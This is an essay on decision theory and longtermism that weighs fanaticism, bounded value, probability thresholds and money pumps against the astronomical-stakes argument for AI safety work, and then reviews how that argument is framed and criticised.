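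Critics sometimes dismiss all work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use the term for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is anywhere near Ord's 10%, a large, well-chosen programme of safety work is not a Pascal's mugging. A critic who thinks such a programme has only a 1 in 10^16 chance of helping is disputing the estimates of the risk and of what the work can achieve, and can make that case without objecting to fanaticism.

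## Proposed limits on fanaticism and what they cost

People who reject fanaticism still need a rule for comparing long shots with sure benefits. The proposed rules differ in how they handle a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 10^-10 chance of securing a future of 10^52 lives. (Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* uses a similar choice with a chance of 10^-18.) The long shot saves 10^42 lives on average, so anyone who maximizes the expected number of lives will take it.

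This choice has two versions. In the first, the vast future is impossible unless the long shot succeeds. In the second, humanity already has a good chance of reaching it, say 95%, and the long shot adds 10^-10 to that chance. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that real decisions are like the second version, since humanity might survive even if you do nothing and might go extinct even if you act. He expects anyone who finds the long shot fanatical in the first version to feel the same about the second, but some of the proposed rules treat the two differently.

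### Limiting value

One proposal is that value has an upper limit. For example, N lives might have a value of N ÷ (N + K), where K is some large number. Value then rises almost in proportion to the number of lives while N is far below K, and gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. If K is a trillion, the options in the first version are worth:

- 1,000 people for certain: 1,000 ÷ 10^12 = 10^-9
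- the long shot: 10^-10 × 1 = 10^-10

Saving the 1,000 people is ten times as good as the long shot, and no larger payoff could change that. But the result depends on K, the limit on value. If K is 10^13, the options are equally good, and if it is 10^16, the long shot is a thousand times better. Kosonen warns in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high limit still leads to choices that seem fanatical.

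The main cost is that improvements hardly matter once there is already a lot of value. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a choice that depends on a fair coin:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | Two hours of misery |

If there is a limit on how good things can get, and ten billion happy years come close to it, then avoiding an extra hour of misery matters more than multiplying those years by 10^70. This result doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept. It could justify raising the number of people who suffer for a year from 10^10 to 10^80 if a coin lands heads, just to give one person a second enjoyable day if it lands tails.

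Good things far away also affect the result. Suppose K is a trillion and other galaxies already contain 10^15 good lives. Saving 1,000 people is then worth only about 10^-15, a millionth as much as before, while the long shot is worth about 10^-13. Both are nearly worthless, and the long shot is now the better option. Some formulas would keep the original order but still make both options nearly worthless. Beckstead and Thomas find it deeply implausible that helping a billion people out of extreme poverty could be trivial because life is going well in other galaxies.

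In the second version of the choice, saving 1,000 people adds almost nothing if the vast future comes about. It matters only in the other 5% of cases, so it is worth about 5 × 10^-11, half as much as the long shot. Someone who adopts a limit to avoid fanaticism may therefore still choose a tiny reduction in extinction risk over saving 1,000 people. This becomes more likely the safer humanity already is.

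Some defenders put the limit on utility instead of value. They can say that each extra life is as good as the last, but that we shouldn't take ever greater risks to add more. The coin example raises the same problem for this view. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) also shows that if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of people's welfare, bounded theories sometimes recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some.

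### Large background populations

The average view works much like a limit on value, with the size of the background population, N, in place of K. If saving a life counts the same as adding one, and all these lives are better than average by the same amount, an average utilitarian should save the 1,000 people when N is below about 10^13 and take the long shot when it is higher. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, so counting only humans favours saving the 1,000, but including insects and other animals favours the long shot.

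Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result about theories that don't simply add up what each individual contributes. With a large enough background population, many of these theories rank one population above another whenever a corresponding additive theory does. Average utilitarianism comes to match critical-level utilitarianism, on which a life adds value only if its welfare is above a fixed level, here the background average. Several egalitarian theories come to match prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to the worse off.

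Rejecting the total view gives less protection from the astronomical-stakes argument than it seems to. But how large the background population has to be depends on the populations we compare. An average utilitarian would treat 10^52 lives as 10^42 times as important as 10^10 lives only if the background population were much larger than 10^52. The background population is also smaller for anyone who gives animals less weight.

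### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. The simplest version ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold and maximizes expected value over the rest. You save the 1,000 people if the threshold is one in a million, but take the long shot if it is one in a trillion. No natural gap separates probabilities that matter from ones that don't, so any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

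The rule also depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a threshold of one in a billion and an offer of another year of happy life. We could describe that year as one certain outcome, or as a trillion slightly different years, each with a probability below the threshold. Under the second description, the rule would make us ignore them all. Similarly, a project with a 1% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe might do so in countless ways, each extremely unlikely, so the rule could make us ignore it too.

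A better version ignores a fixed share of the best and worst possibilities, such as the top and bottom 0.001%, except to break ties. Its rankings don't depend on how we divide the outcomes. But it gives a chance just above the threshold infinitely more weight than one just below it. For example, it ranks improving 10^80 lives with a probability slightly under 0.001% no higher than improving one life with a probability slightly over 0.001%.

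This version also gives different answers to the two forms of the choice. If the vast future is otherwise impossible, it falls within the ignored 0.001%, and you save the 1,000 people. If the vast future already has a 95% chance, it is not an extreme possibility, so the extra 10^-10 counts in full and you take the long shot. Tarsney observes that for small changes in a middling risk of extinction, this rule is as fanatical as maximizing expected value.

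He describes a stricter rule that would save the 1,000 people in both versions. It always prefers a sure improvement to a small enough change in probability, no matter what is at stake. The trouble is that it can lead to a certain loss. Suppose that you have a ticket for 1,000,001 happy days and that someone is about to draw a number from one to a million:

1. The first trade adds one day to your ticket whatever happens, but takes away 1,000,001 days if the number is 1.
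2. The second trade adds another day, but takes away 1,000,001 days if the number is 2.
3. The trades continue in this way until there has been one for every number.

Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances accepts every trade. By the end, each number on the ticket has gained a million days and lost 1,000,001, so the ticket is worth exactly a million days, one fewer than at the start. Tarsney proves that any rule of this kind leads to such a cycle, assuming only that every outcome could be better and that a better outcome for certain beats a worse one for certain. With a threshold of 10^-15, the cycle takes 10^15 trades, so it poses little practical danger, but he still considers it a serious drawback.

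Shorter sequences can trap people too. Suppose you ignore chances below one in a million, and would rather have a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a vast number of people than save 1,000 for certain. You hold a ticket for that chance, but it is valid only if you first win a draw, which you have a 1% chance of doing. Before the draw, your chance of saving the vast number is one in ten million, which you ignore, so you pay a dollar to switch to a ticket that saves the 1,000 if you win. If you win, the chance of saving the vast number with the original ticket rises to 1 in 100,000, so you pay another dollar to switch back. You are worse off whatever happens in the draw.

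Kosonen calls this type of trap the Independence Money Pump and considers it a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. You could avoid the trap by making a plan and sticking to it, but you would then have to refuse a trade that seems to be an improvement when it is offered.

A clever trader can exploit fanatics as well. Kosonen describes someone with a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg game. Once they learn the result, they will pay $100 to swap it for an ordinary St Petersburg game, because they value the game above any finite result. Foreseeing this, they pay $50 in advance to keep the ticket they already have. This example requires a game with infinitely many possible results, whereas people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited with just a few simple gambles.

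A related proposal is to ignore whatever you know won't happen. If you know that the long shot will fail, you should save the 1,000 people. Instead of deciding where to set the threshold, you then have to decide when you can know that a very improbable event won't happen. Many people would say they don't know that their lottery ticket will lose, even if the odds against it are enormous.

Tarsney suggests that sometimes neither a long shot nor a sure benefit is rationally required. You may then choose either, as long as your choices don't add up to a certain loss. In the ticket example, you could accept the first 999,999 trades but would have to refuse the last. This avoids the cycle but gives donors little guidance, since two people with the same values and evidence could spend their whole lives on opposite priorities without either making a mistake.

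### When the universe makes long shots compulsory

In his 2019 paper, Tarsney proposed another way to make some long shots optional. His theory permits any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total of value, and a better chance of reaching some. By itself, this rule allows almost any choice, even a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first gives a better chance of saving someone.

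The theory becomes much stricter if you are uncertain how much value there is in the rest of the universe, for the same reason as in Wilkinson's example of ancient Egypt. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two people or kill one. If your uncertainty is spread widely enough, then for any total value you choose, the gamble is about twice as likely to raise the universe's total above that level as to drop it below. The gamble then dominates doing nothing, so the theory requires you to take it.

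Tarsney works through an example in which you are 95% confident that the value elsewhere falls within a range of 1,000 lives. You can do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of killing one person and some smaller chance of saving others. The table shows how large that smaller chance has to be:

| People saved if it succeeds | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
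|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance requires nearly the same chance of success as expected value does, but for the longer shot it requires a chance about twelve times as high as expected value does.

A long shot can't dominate a sure benefit if its chance of success is below some minimum, however large the payoff. When the sure benefit is saving one person, this minimum is roughly 1 divided by the width of your uncertainty, measured in lives (the narrowest range with a 50% chance of containing the truth). Tarsney considers a width of 10^9 lives conservative. At that width, you must take a long shot that raises the chance of an astronomical future by clearly more than about 10^-9, but you may decline one that raises it by less than that. Replacing a payoff of 10^52 lives with an infinite one would barely change the minimum.

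Saving 1,000 people raises the minimum probability by a factor of about 1,000, to 10^-6, so the 10^-10 long shot is optional. But if your uncertainty is much wider than 10^13 lives, Tarsney's theory requires you to take it. He thinks the width should be far greater than 10^9, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how much life it contains, so his theory may leave people less freedom to refuse long shots than his conservative figure suggests. He accepts this and says we would then have found a better argument for such gambles than we had before.

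Tarsney's theory faces the objection Wilkinson raised with the Indus Valley example. It makes your obligations depend on your ignorance of remote facts, in this case about other galaxies. Tarsney also leaves largely open how the theory would work if the universe is infinite, which many cosmologists consider possible.

### Distrusting extreme estimates

All these rules take the estimates of 10^-10 and 10^52 for granted. In a 2011 post for GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky argued that we should instead combine a rough estimate with our prior, meaning what we would have expected before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the adjusted estimate is:

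- prior + (estimate − prior) × S² ÷ (S² + E²)

Suppose our prior is that projects like the long shot save about 100 people on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that the error in the estimate of 10^42 expected lives has a standard deviation of 10^42. The estimate then raises our expectation by only about 10^-36 of a life, so we should save the 1,000 people instead. If the error grows along with the estimate, very large estimates eventually raise our expectation less than modest ones do.

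This is good advice for comparing ordinary charities, whose claimed results often shrink when checked. It is less convincing for 10^42 lives, because the result depends on the shape of the bell curve far beyond anything we have observed. On that curve, the probability of a project this good has more than 10^77 zeros after the decimal point, and no experience with charities could justify such confidence. If we instead use bell curves for the exponents, and are equally unsure of the prior and the estimate, the adjusted exponent is halfway between 2 and 42, which gives 10^22 lives and makes the long shot win easily.

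Robin Hanson offered a different discount in response to Yudkowsky's 2007 post about Pascal's mugging. If one person can decide the fate of 10^52 others, almost everyone is one of the others. So, before looking at any evidence, you should think there is only about a 1 in 10^52 chance that you are that person. Multiplying this by 10^52 gives one expected life, and any larger number gives the same result. On this reasoning, you should save the 1,000 people.

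Yudkowsky called this the leverage penalty and objected that it can be too strong for any evidence to overcome. If the mugger tore open the sky and showed you the people he was threatening, you would still have to conclude that you were hallucinating. You might also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics because it implies that you could help too many people.

The objection is decisive for numbers as large as those in his mugging, but less so for 10^52. Raising a probability from 10^-52 to 10^-10 requires evidence that is about 10^42 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ordinary observation can provide evidence that strong. Anyone who looks through a shuffled pack of cards can be confident that they are in one particular order out of 8 × 10^67. Defenders of the astronomical argument can say that we have similarly clear evidence of our position, because we can see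 that nobody has settled the galaxy yet. Critics will answer, as in the doomsday argument, that being so early is a reason to doubt that a vast future will follow.

### Is AI safety work a long shot?

Many advocates reply that none of this affects the case for AI safety, because the risk of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison between his work and the mugging he invented because he considers catastrophe likely. But a decision also depends on how much someone can change the risk. The table uses Ord's estimate of 10% and Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk. It also assumes that a researcher costs $200,000 a year and is as useful as any other spending of that size.

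| Contribution | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A government or foundation spends $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| A researcher works on the problem for 40 years | 1 in 125,000 |
| A researcher works on it for one year | 1 in 5 million |
| A donor gives $100 | 1 in 10 billion |

The donor's chance is the same 10^-10 as in the common case, but $100 can't save 1,000 people by other means. On these figures, $100 also saves more lives on average through AI safety than through malaria nets, even counting only people alive today. So a donor can prefer AI safety without valuing astronomical numbers of future lives, unless they ignore chances as small as 10^-10.

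Donors who ignore small probabilities face a collective action problem. Ten million people who each give $100 can pay for the billion-dollar programme. If they all ignore their own small chance of making a difference, nobody gives, and they lose a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, even though they would all have considered that chance worth the money. Kosonen's thesis discusses whether people who ignore small probabilities should instead consider what their group can achieve. In a Global Priorities Institute working paper, she argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

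Voting raises the same issue. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by $1,000, the expected value of a vote to the country is $5,000. Few people would call voting for that reason a Pascal's mugging. As Tarsney notes, a vote slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, much as safety work might slightly raise humanity's chance of survival.

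But we know how votes decide elections, and we can estimate the chance of a tie from polls and past results. Nobody has comparable evidence for Greaves and MacAskill's 1%. Each worker in the campaign to eradicate smallpox also had little influence on the final result, but those workers protected the people they vaccinated, so their efforts would have been worthwhile even if the campaign had failed. Much AI safety research has no such guaranteed benefit.

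Evaluating contributions as a group helps only when they add up. If ten million people paid Pascal's mugger, he would be no more likely to have magic powers, so paying him would still be a bad bet. A $100 donation to AI safety, by contrast, has a small chance of success mainly because it is a small part of a large programme.

Tarsney thinks we should care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we personally make. If history is very sensitive to small events, almost anything you do could have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The chance that your action matters would then be large, but the difference between the two chances, which is what a donor has to estimate, could still be minute.

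The reply that AI risk is not tiny therefore works well for a government or large foundation that accepts estimates like those in the table. It doesn't help someone who agrees that the risk is 10% but thinks a billion dollars would remove only a trillionth of it. On that estimate, the billion-dollar programme would have a 1 in 10 trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the same money spent on malaria nets would save about 250,000 people. Only the size of the future could then justify the programme, and the odds would be a thousand times longer than in the common case.

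## How the framing persuades and whom it puts off

Advocates of prioritizing AI risk have often begun with how many galaxies humanity's descendants might settle, because this makes an obscure cause seem like the most important one in the world. It also leads many listeners to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. A government that already puts the risk from AI at 10% doesn't need the argument to justify acting.

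### Empty rooms and oceans of tears

Bostrom began his 2003 paper by remarking that, as he wrote, "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". Few people had seen anything wrong with stars shining on lifeless planets for billions of years, but an empty room suggests that somebody is missing, because people build rooms for someone to use. He then called the wasted energy "our great common endowment", as though we had inherited it and were letting it run down.

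In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom describes the future as something we are losing, though he could equally have described it as something to gain. Losing 10^38 lives for every century we delay settling the supercluster sounds like a disaster that has already started, whereas one day making room for 10^38 people would sound like a distant ambition. Calling these lives "lost" also takes part of the argument for granted, because on a person-affecting view nobody loses anything if those people never exist. Bostrom discusses that view only later in the paper.

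Stating the loss as 10^29 lives per second makes it feel even more urgent. But a second is only about one part in 30 quadrillion of a billion-year future, and Bostrom went on to argue that safety matters more than speed. A reader who remembers the opening better than the argument could easily conclude that we should hurry.

He also offered an "even more conservative" estimate without digital minds. Readers who suspect him of exaggerating see that this estimate is 16 zeros shorter and still exceeds ten trillion lives a second. He added that what matters is "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge". But both estimates assume that a civilization settles every star in the supercluster, which is not a conservative assumption.

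In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom printed his later estimate of 10^58 lives with all its zeros, then illustrated it. If one teardrop of joy stands for all the happiness in a life, he wrote, the tears could "fill and refill the Earth's oceans every second" for a hundred billion billion millennia. With a teardrop of a twentieth of a millilitre, they would last about a hundred times longer. Hardly anyone could feel the difference, so the picture conveys that the number is vast but not how vast. Bostrom ended by saying it is really important to "make sure these truly are tears of joy", which makes people alive now responsible for everyone after them.

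In March 2026, somebody reposted this passage on an online forum where many readers already knew the argument. One enthusiast wrote that we lose entire galaxies with every second of delay. On Ord's figures we lose about three galaxies a year, so this exaggerates the loss by a factor of at least ten million. The same reader called 10^58 lives a conservative lower bound, although it is an estimate of what the universe could hold if settlement succeeded everywhere. When someone mentioned that aliens might take much of the space first, another reader suggested dividing the number of lives by a thousand or so. That answer is reasonable, but it also shows how little objections to the number trouble people who accept the argument.

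Other readers were less comfortable with the framing. One thought that putting a number on the future made it seem measurable when we know very little about it, especially if its inhabitants turn out to be nothing like individual humans. Another said that the doomsday and simulation arguments kept moving that reader's sense of cosmic importance up and down by about 60 powers of ten.

### What the numbers did for a small movement

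In the summer of 2015, Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who sympathized with effective altruism, attended one of the movement's conferences, held at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. His report, which appears in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), opens with an organizer telling the audience that everyone in the room is trying to figure out how to save the world.

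An excerpt in Boing Boing (2015) reports the arithmetic behind the argument. About 108 billion people had lived by then, and if humanity lasts another 50 million years, the total could reach three quadrillion. Those 108 billion would be only 0.0036% of the total, which could make a person feel insignificant. But there would also be about 400,000 future people for each person alive in 2015. If people alive in 2015 could decide whether those future people ever lived, the same person could feel extremely important.

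Matthews worried about how people used such numbers. The common response to his doubts about AI work, as quoted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), was that even an infinitesimal increase in the chance of 10^52 future lives "still trumps global poverty". Several people told him that poverty was a "rounding error". In an excerpt in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he complained that effective altruism's ideas increasingly reflected its members' class position and interests, and that computer scientists had found a reason to think computer science was the best way to save the world.

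Readers can reasonably be suspicious of a conclusion that suits the people who reach it, but this doesn't tell us whether the conclusion is wrong. Matthews also objected more directly that nobody knew the probabilities. A $1,000 donation might reduce the risk by one part in 10^17, which would make it brilliant, or by about one part in 10^65, which would make it worthless.

Scott Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), replied that nobody should use a probability as small as 10^-65. To reach one that small, he had to imagine that, in one particular second, a tornado picks up a researcher, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. He also had to imagine that the next presidential election is a tie between Trump and Sanders, and that the researcher wins the lottery twice in a row. A donation, he argued, is surely more likely to help than that. This is a good reply if a donation can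 only help, but if it might also do harm, its value depends on the difference between the two chances, which can be as close to zero as you like, or negative.

Alexander also claimed that people worried about AI don't depend on the argument from tiny probabilities or use it very often. Matthews, who had just spent a weekend with them, got a different impression. Both may be right, since people at a friendly conference might say things they would leave out of a careful article.

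Two staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They pointed out that people worried about AI were a minority in the movement and that the conference had also included talks on poverty and animal welfare, one of which was published as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). They called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor, and argued that reducing poverty has lasting benefits. But if 10^52 lives are at stake and donors should simply maximize expected value, poverty relief for its own sake really is a rounding error. The staff members rejected that description without explaining which step of the calculation they disputed.

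The scale of the stakes attracted some recruits. One commenter in *We should say more than x-risk is high* accepted that longtermism might be unnecessary for persuading people, but said it felt like "one of the most important ideas I've come across in my life". It is difficult to tell how typical this is. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic cited larger surveys in which effective altruists as a whole ranked global poverty slightly ahead of AI risk, while the most involved members favoured longtermist causes. Longtermism may have made people more involved, or those who disagreed with it may have drifted away.

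### Arguing from the danger to people alive now

By 2022, some people inside the movement wanted to drop the cosmic future from introductions. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* that two claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was probably 10 to 20%. He doubted total utilitarianism and cared more about people alive now than about distant generations, but didn't think these views made any important difference to what he should do.

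Nanda's main point was that both claims already sound strange to most people, and each extra premise gives them another chance to reject the argument. Someone who rejects the total view might stop listening before hearing any evidence about AI.

Commenters objected that a serious danger isn't enough to make AI the top priority. Someone who works on factory farming already has an important and neglected problem, so an advocate has to explain why AI matters more, and the size of the future may be the only explanation that works. Others pointed out that a risk can be large without anyone having a good plan to reduce it, and that some well-meant work on AI or pandemics might make things worse. Nanda replied that in practice most disagreements are about facts, so the moral questions can come later.

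Later in 2022, Alexander made a similar argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. Counting only people alive today, he estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the best charities. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably reduce it by much more than one in a million.

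In his reply, MacAskill made what now looks like the best objection to a pitch that appeals only to the interests of people alive today. People who hear how much AI might do for them, perhaps including "a digital immortality of bliss", and who think the risk is small may want to build it faster. He compared this with telling people to eat less meat for their health, which can lead them to replace beef with chicken and so harm more animals. Bostrom's 2026 paper supports this worry to some extent, since counting only people alive today led him to recommend haste in many scenarios.

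A psychology professor who joined the discussion of *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* suspected that people would tire of hearing only about danger and also need a future worth protecting. But he warned that posthuman futures put off religious and conservative listeners, some of whom might prefer a quick nuclear war followed by heaven to billions of years of soulless machines. He suggested that Christians might respond better to hearing about all the future souls who could be saved. He acknowledged that it was an empirical question how many people would prefer hopeful visions to warnings.

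The most prominent recent attempt to persuade the public, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps to the simple warning. Its central claim is that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. That claim can terrify readers who have no opinion about 10^58 digital lives.

### What surveys and experiments have found

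Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to effective altruism, tested several ways of describing these causes in three pilot studies:

| Participants | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 US adults | Short descriptions of causes, in milder or more controversial wording | Wording mattered a lot for digital minds and farmed animals, but not for pandemics or climate change |
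| About 2,100 US adults | Names of ideas, descriptions of them, or both | People liked longtermism least in all three forms |
| About 1,200 UK adults | Named and described ideas and causes | AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk came top, and longtermism came last |

In the British study, the researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the second least popular idea, over longtermism. That gap is large, but the descriptions differed in more than one way. The American study described longtermism as an abstract view about effects that might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but illustrated catastrophic risk reduction with examples such as pandemics and nuclear war. People may have disliked the distant future, the abstraction or an unfamiliar word ending in "ism".

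The first study suggests that mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. The more controversial description of pandemic work said that future pandemics could threaten "the destruction of humanity", and people liked it about as much as the milder one. The largest estimates of future lives depend on digital minds, which were among the least popular causes in either wording, although many people were neutral about them.

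Earlier tests by the same organization had produced more favorable results for longtermism. According to MacAskill's 2022 summary, the educated public reacted about equally well to messages about longtermism and existential risk. One of the most successful messages said that we should ensure a good future for our children's children and their children. Another warned of "uncomfortably high" odds that people's own children or grandchildren would face a catastrophe. A critic pointed out that most of the successful messages were about risk. They also refer to a few generations rather than millions of years.

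People's intuitions about what will persuade others are not very reliable. Before Rethink Priorities published its pilots, users of a prediction market guessed the results of six comparisons and got four wrong. For example, they expected the British public to prefer effective giving to AI safety, but the public preferred AI safety.

*Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reported from three preregistered studies that a longer explanation of longtermist arguments can make people care more about the future. In the 2019 experiments on extinction, a few sentences about the long-term consequences also changed many people's answers. But before hearing the arguments, more people seem to favour the present. In two surveys that a commenter describes in *Older people may place less moral value on the far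 future*, 47 to 61% of respondents leaned towards helping people now, while 18 to 34% leaned towards treating future people as equally important. Older respondents favoured the present more strongly.

None of these studies tests the effect of the astronomical numbers. Researchers would need to give different groups the same message about AI and change only the number of lives at stake, for example from eight billion to 10^16 or 10^52. Research on scope insensitivity suggests that the larger numbers would add little concern, and they might make the message less believable.

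Greater concern for the future might not change people's views about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse guests' arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found contradictions in 82% of them. The disagreements came mainly from beliefs about causes and forecasts, not from values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both considered extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and whether people could recover from mistakes.

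Podcast guests aren't representative of the public, and they may have reasons they never mention. But if the main dispute is whether AI is likely to kill us, telling a sceptic that 10^52 lives are at stake doesn't address it.

### How AI leaders use the same future

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoided cosmic imagery in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" because he thought people take predictions about AI less seriously when they come with uploaded minds and space travel. He wrote instead about matters such as health and poverty, and predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His 2026 essay on the dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology", opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask aliens is how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying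 themselves. The scene gives our generation a special place in history without any estimate of how many people might follow it.

Other technology leaders are less restrained. According to a September 2026 essay in Prospect, Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of uploading his brain to the cloud, Elon Musk wants humanity to live on several planets, and the investor Marc Andreessen has written of becoming "technological supermen". Andreessen also claims in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Like Bostrom's loss per second, this claim treats delay as a continuing disaster, but Andreessen uses it to argue for developing AI faster.

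The Prospect essay connects such visions with the philosopher Günther Anders's view, after Hiroshima, that people had become able to cause far greater destruction than they could imagine. We can picture one dead child but not human extinction, and losing control of an AI is even harder to picture than a nuclear war. The benefits of AI are easier to imagine because its promoters describe them so vividly. The essay contrasts the promoters' outlook with a lesson many people drew from the twentieth century, which was to beware of any future so magnificent that living people begin to look expendable.

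This helps explain why a warning may be less vivid than a promise. But describing a magnificent future does not always encourage people to take risks. Bostrom described one in his 2003 paper to argue for caution.

Cosmic ambitions are also easy to ridicule. In *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, Landymore (2026) mocked Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, for a remark about buying galaxies, and accused him in the headline of ignoring the speed of light. Billions of galaxies may be reachable in principle, but even the nearest large one, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, so reaching it would take millions of years.

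Other critics think the visions reveal what their proponents want to escape. Prospect's *Why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* (2026) describes plans for orbital data centres as a wish to live without obligations to governments, workers or neighbours. Its practical objections are stronger than its guess about motives. It estimates that launching the equipment for one fairly modest data centre would cost $100 billion at the lowest current prices, and that the chips would be obsolete within five years. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* reviews Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, which treats an ever-growing society in space as both implausible and morally dubious.

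O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to protect humanity from it. Such criticism is a problem for AI safety advocates even if it is unfair to some of them. In 2022, MacAskill noticed that many people on Twitter hated the idea of AI risk because they associated it with "tech bros" or a doomsday cult. AI safety was one of the most popular causes in the later British pilot, but participants read a short, neutral description that mentioned neither galaxies nor the people asking them to care.

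## Moral and political objections

Even if every estimate behind the astronomical-stakes argument were right, some critics would still worry about what people might do once they believed it.

### Could the stakes justify mass killing?

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Olle Häggström imagined the head of the CIA telling the American president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon that has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who reasons from Bostrom's numbers might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström has since confirmed that he was responding to Bostrom's 2013 claim about the value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

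Germany had about 82 million people in 2016. If only the 7.4 billion people then alive count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 7,400 lives, so attacking Germany to eliminate that risk would be monstrous even if judged only by expected lives saved. With 10^14 future lives, the expected loss is 100 million, and the attack would save slightly more lives than it took. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16, it would save, in expectation, more than 100 times as many people as it killed.

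Häggström noted that destroying Germany would probably raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million, which reverses the result, but he wasn't confident that world leaders would understand this. A commenter quotes the passage in *Is existential risk a useless category*, a discussion of a paper by Émile Torres. The risk of nuclear war is also a strange reason to spare a country. With 10^16 lives at stake, 82 million deaths matter only as much as a one-in-120-million change in the chance of extinction, so the decision depends almost entirely on the side effects.

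Torres wrote in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021) that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". In one example, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill standing in front of two buttons. The first saves a million living people, and the second adds one in 100 million to the chance that 10^14 people will someday exist. The expected number of people is a million in both cases, and Torres says Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin.

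*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Belfield, 2021) replied that the charge that longtermism justifies mass murder is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. Belfield added that longtermists need not be utilitarians, and that it is odd to accuse people of favouring mass murder when they give high priority to peace and disarmament.

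Astronomical stakes make it easier for consequentialists to justify harming some people to benefit others. An ordinary consequentialist who would kill one person to save five still needs five people in real danger, but someone who counts 10^52 future lives could justify almost any atrocity that had even a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

It is easier to imagine a government adopting less extreme measures. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that powerful states might have to act pre-emptively against existential risks, even if this meant infringing on another country's sovereignty. He later explored whether only mass surveillance could stop individuals from using very destructive technologies. Belfield objects that most of the danger comes from armed forces and large companies, so watching everyone would achieve too little to justify it. This is a good objection if Belfield is right about the main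 sources of danger.

Some drastic proposals don't depend on concern for future generations. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should ban large AI training runs and be willing to bomb data centres used to break the ban. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone alive, which would be reason enough if he were right.

### Side constraints and moral uncertainty

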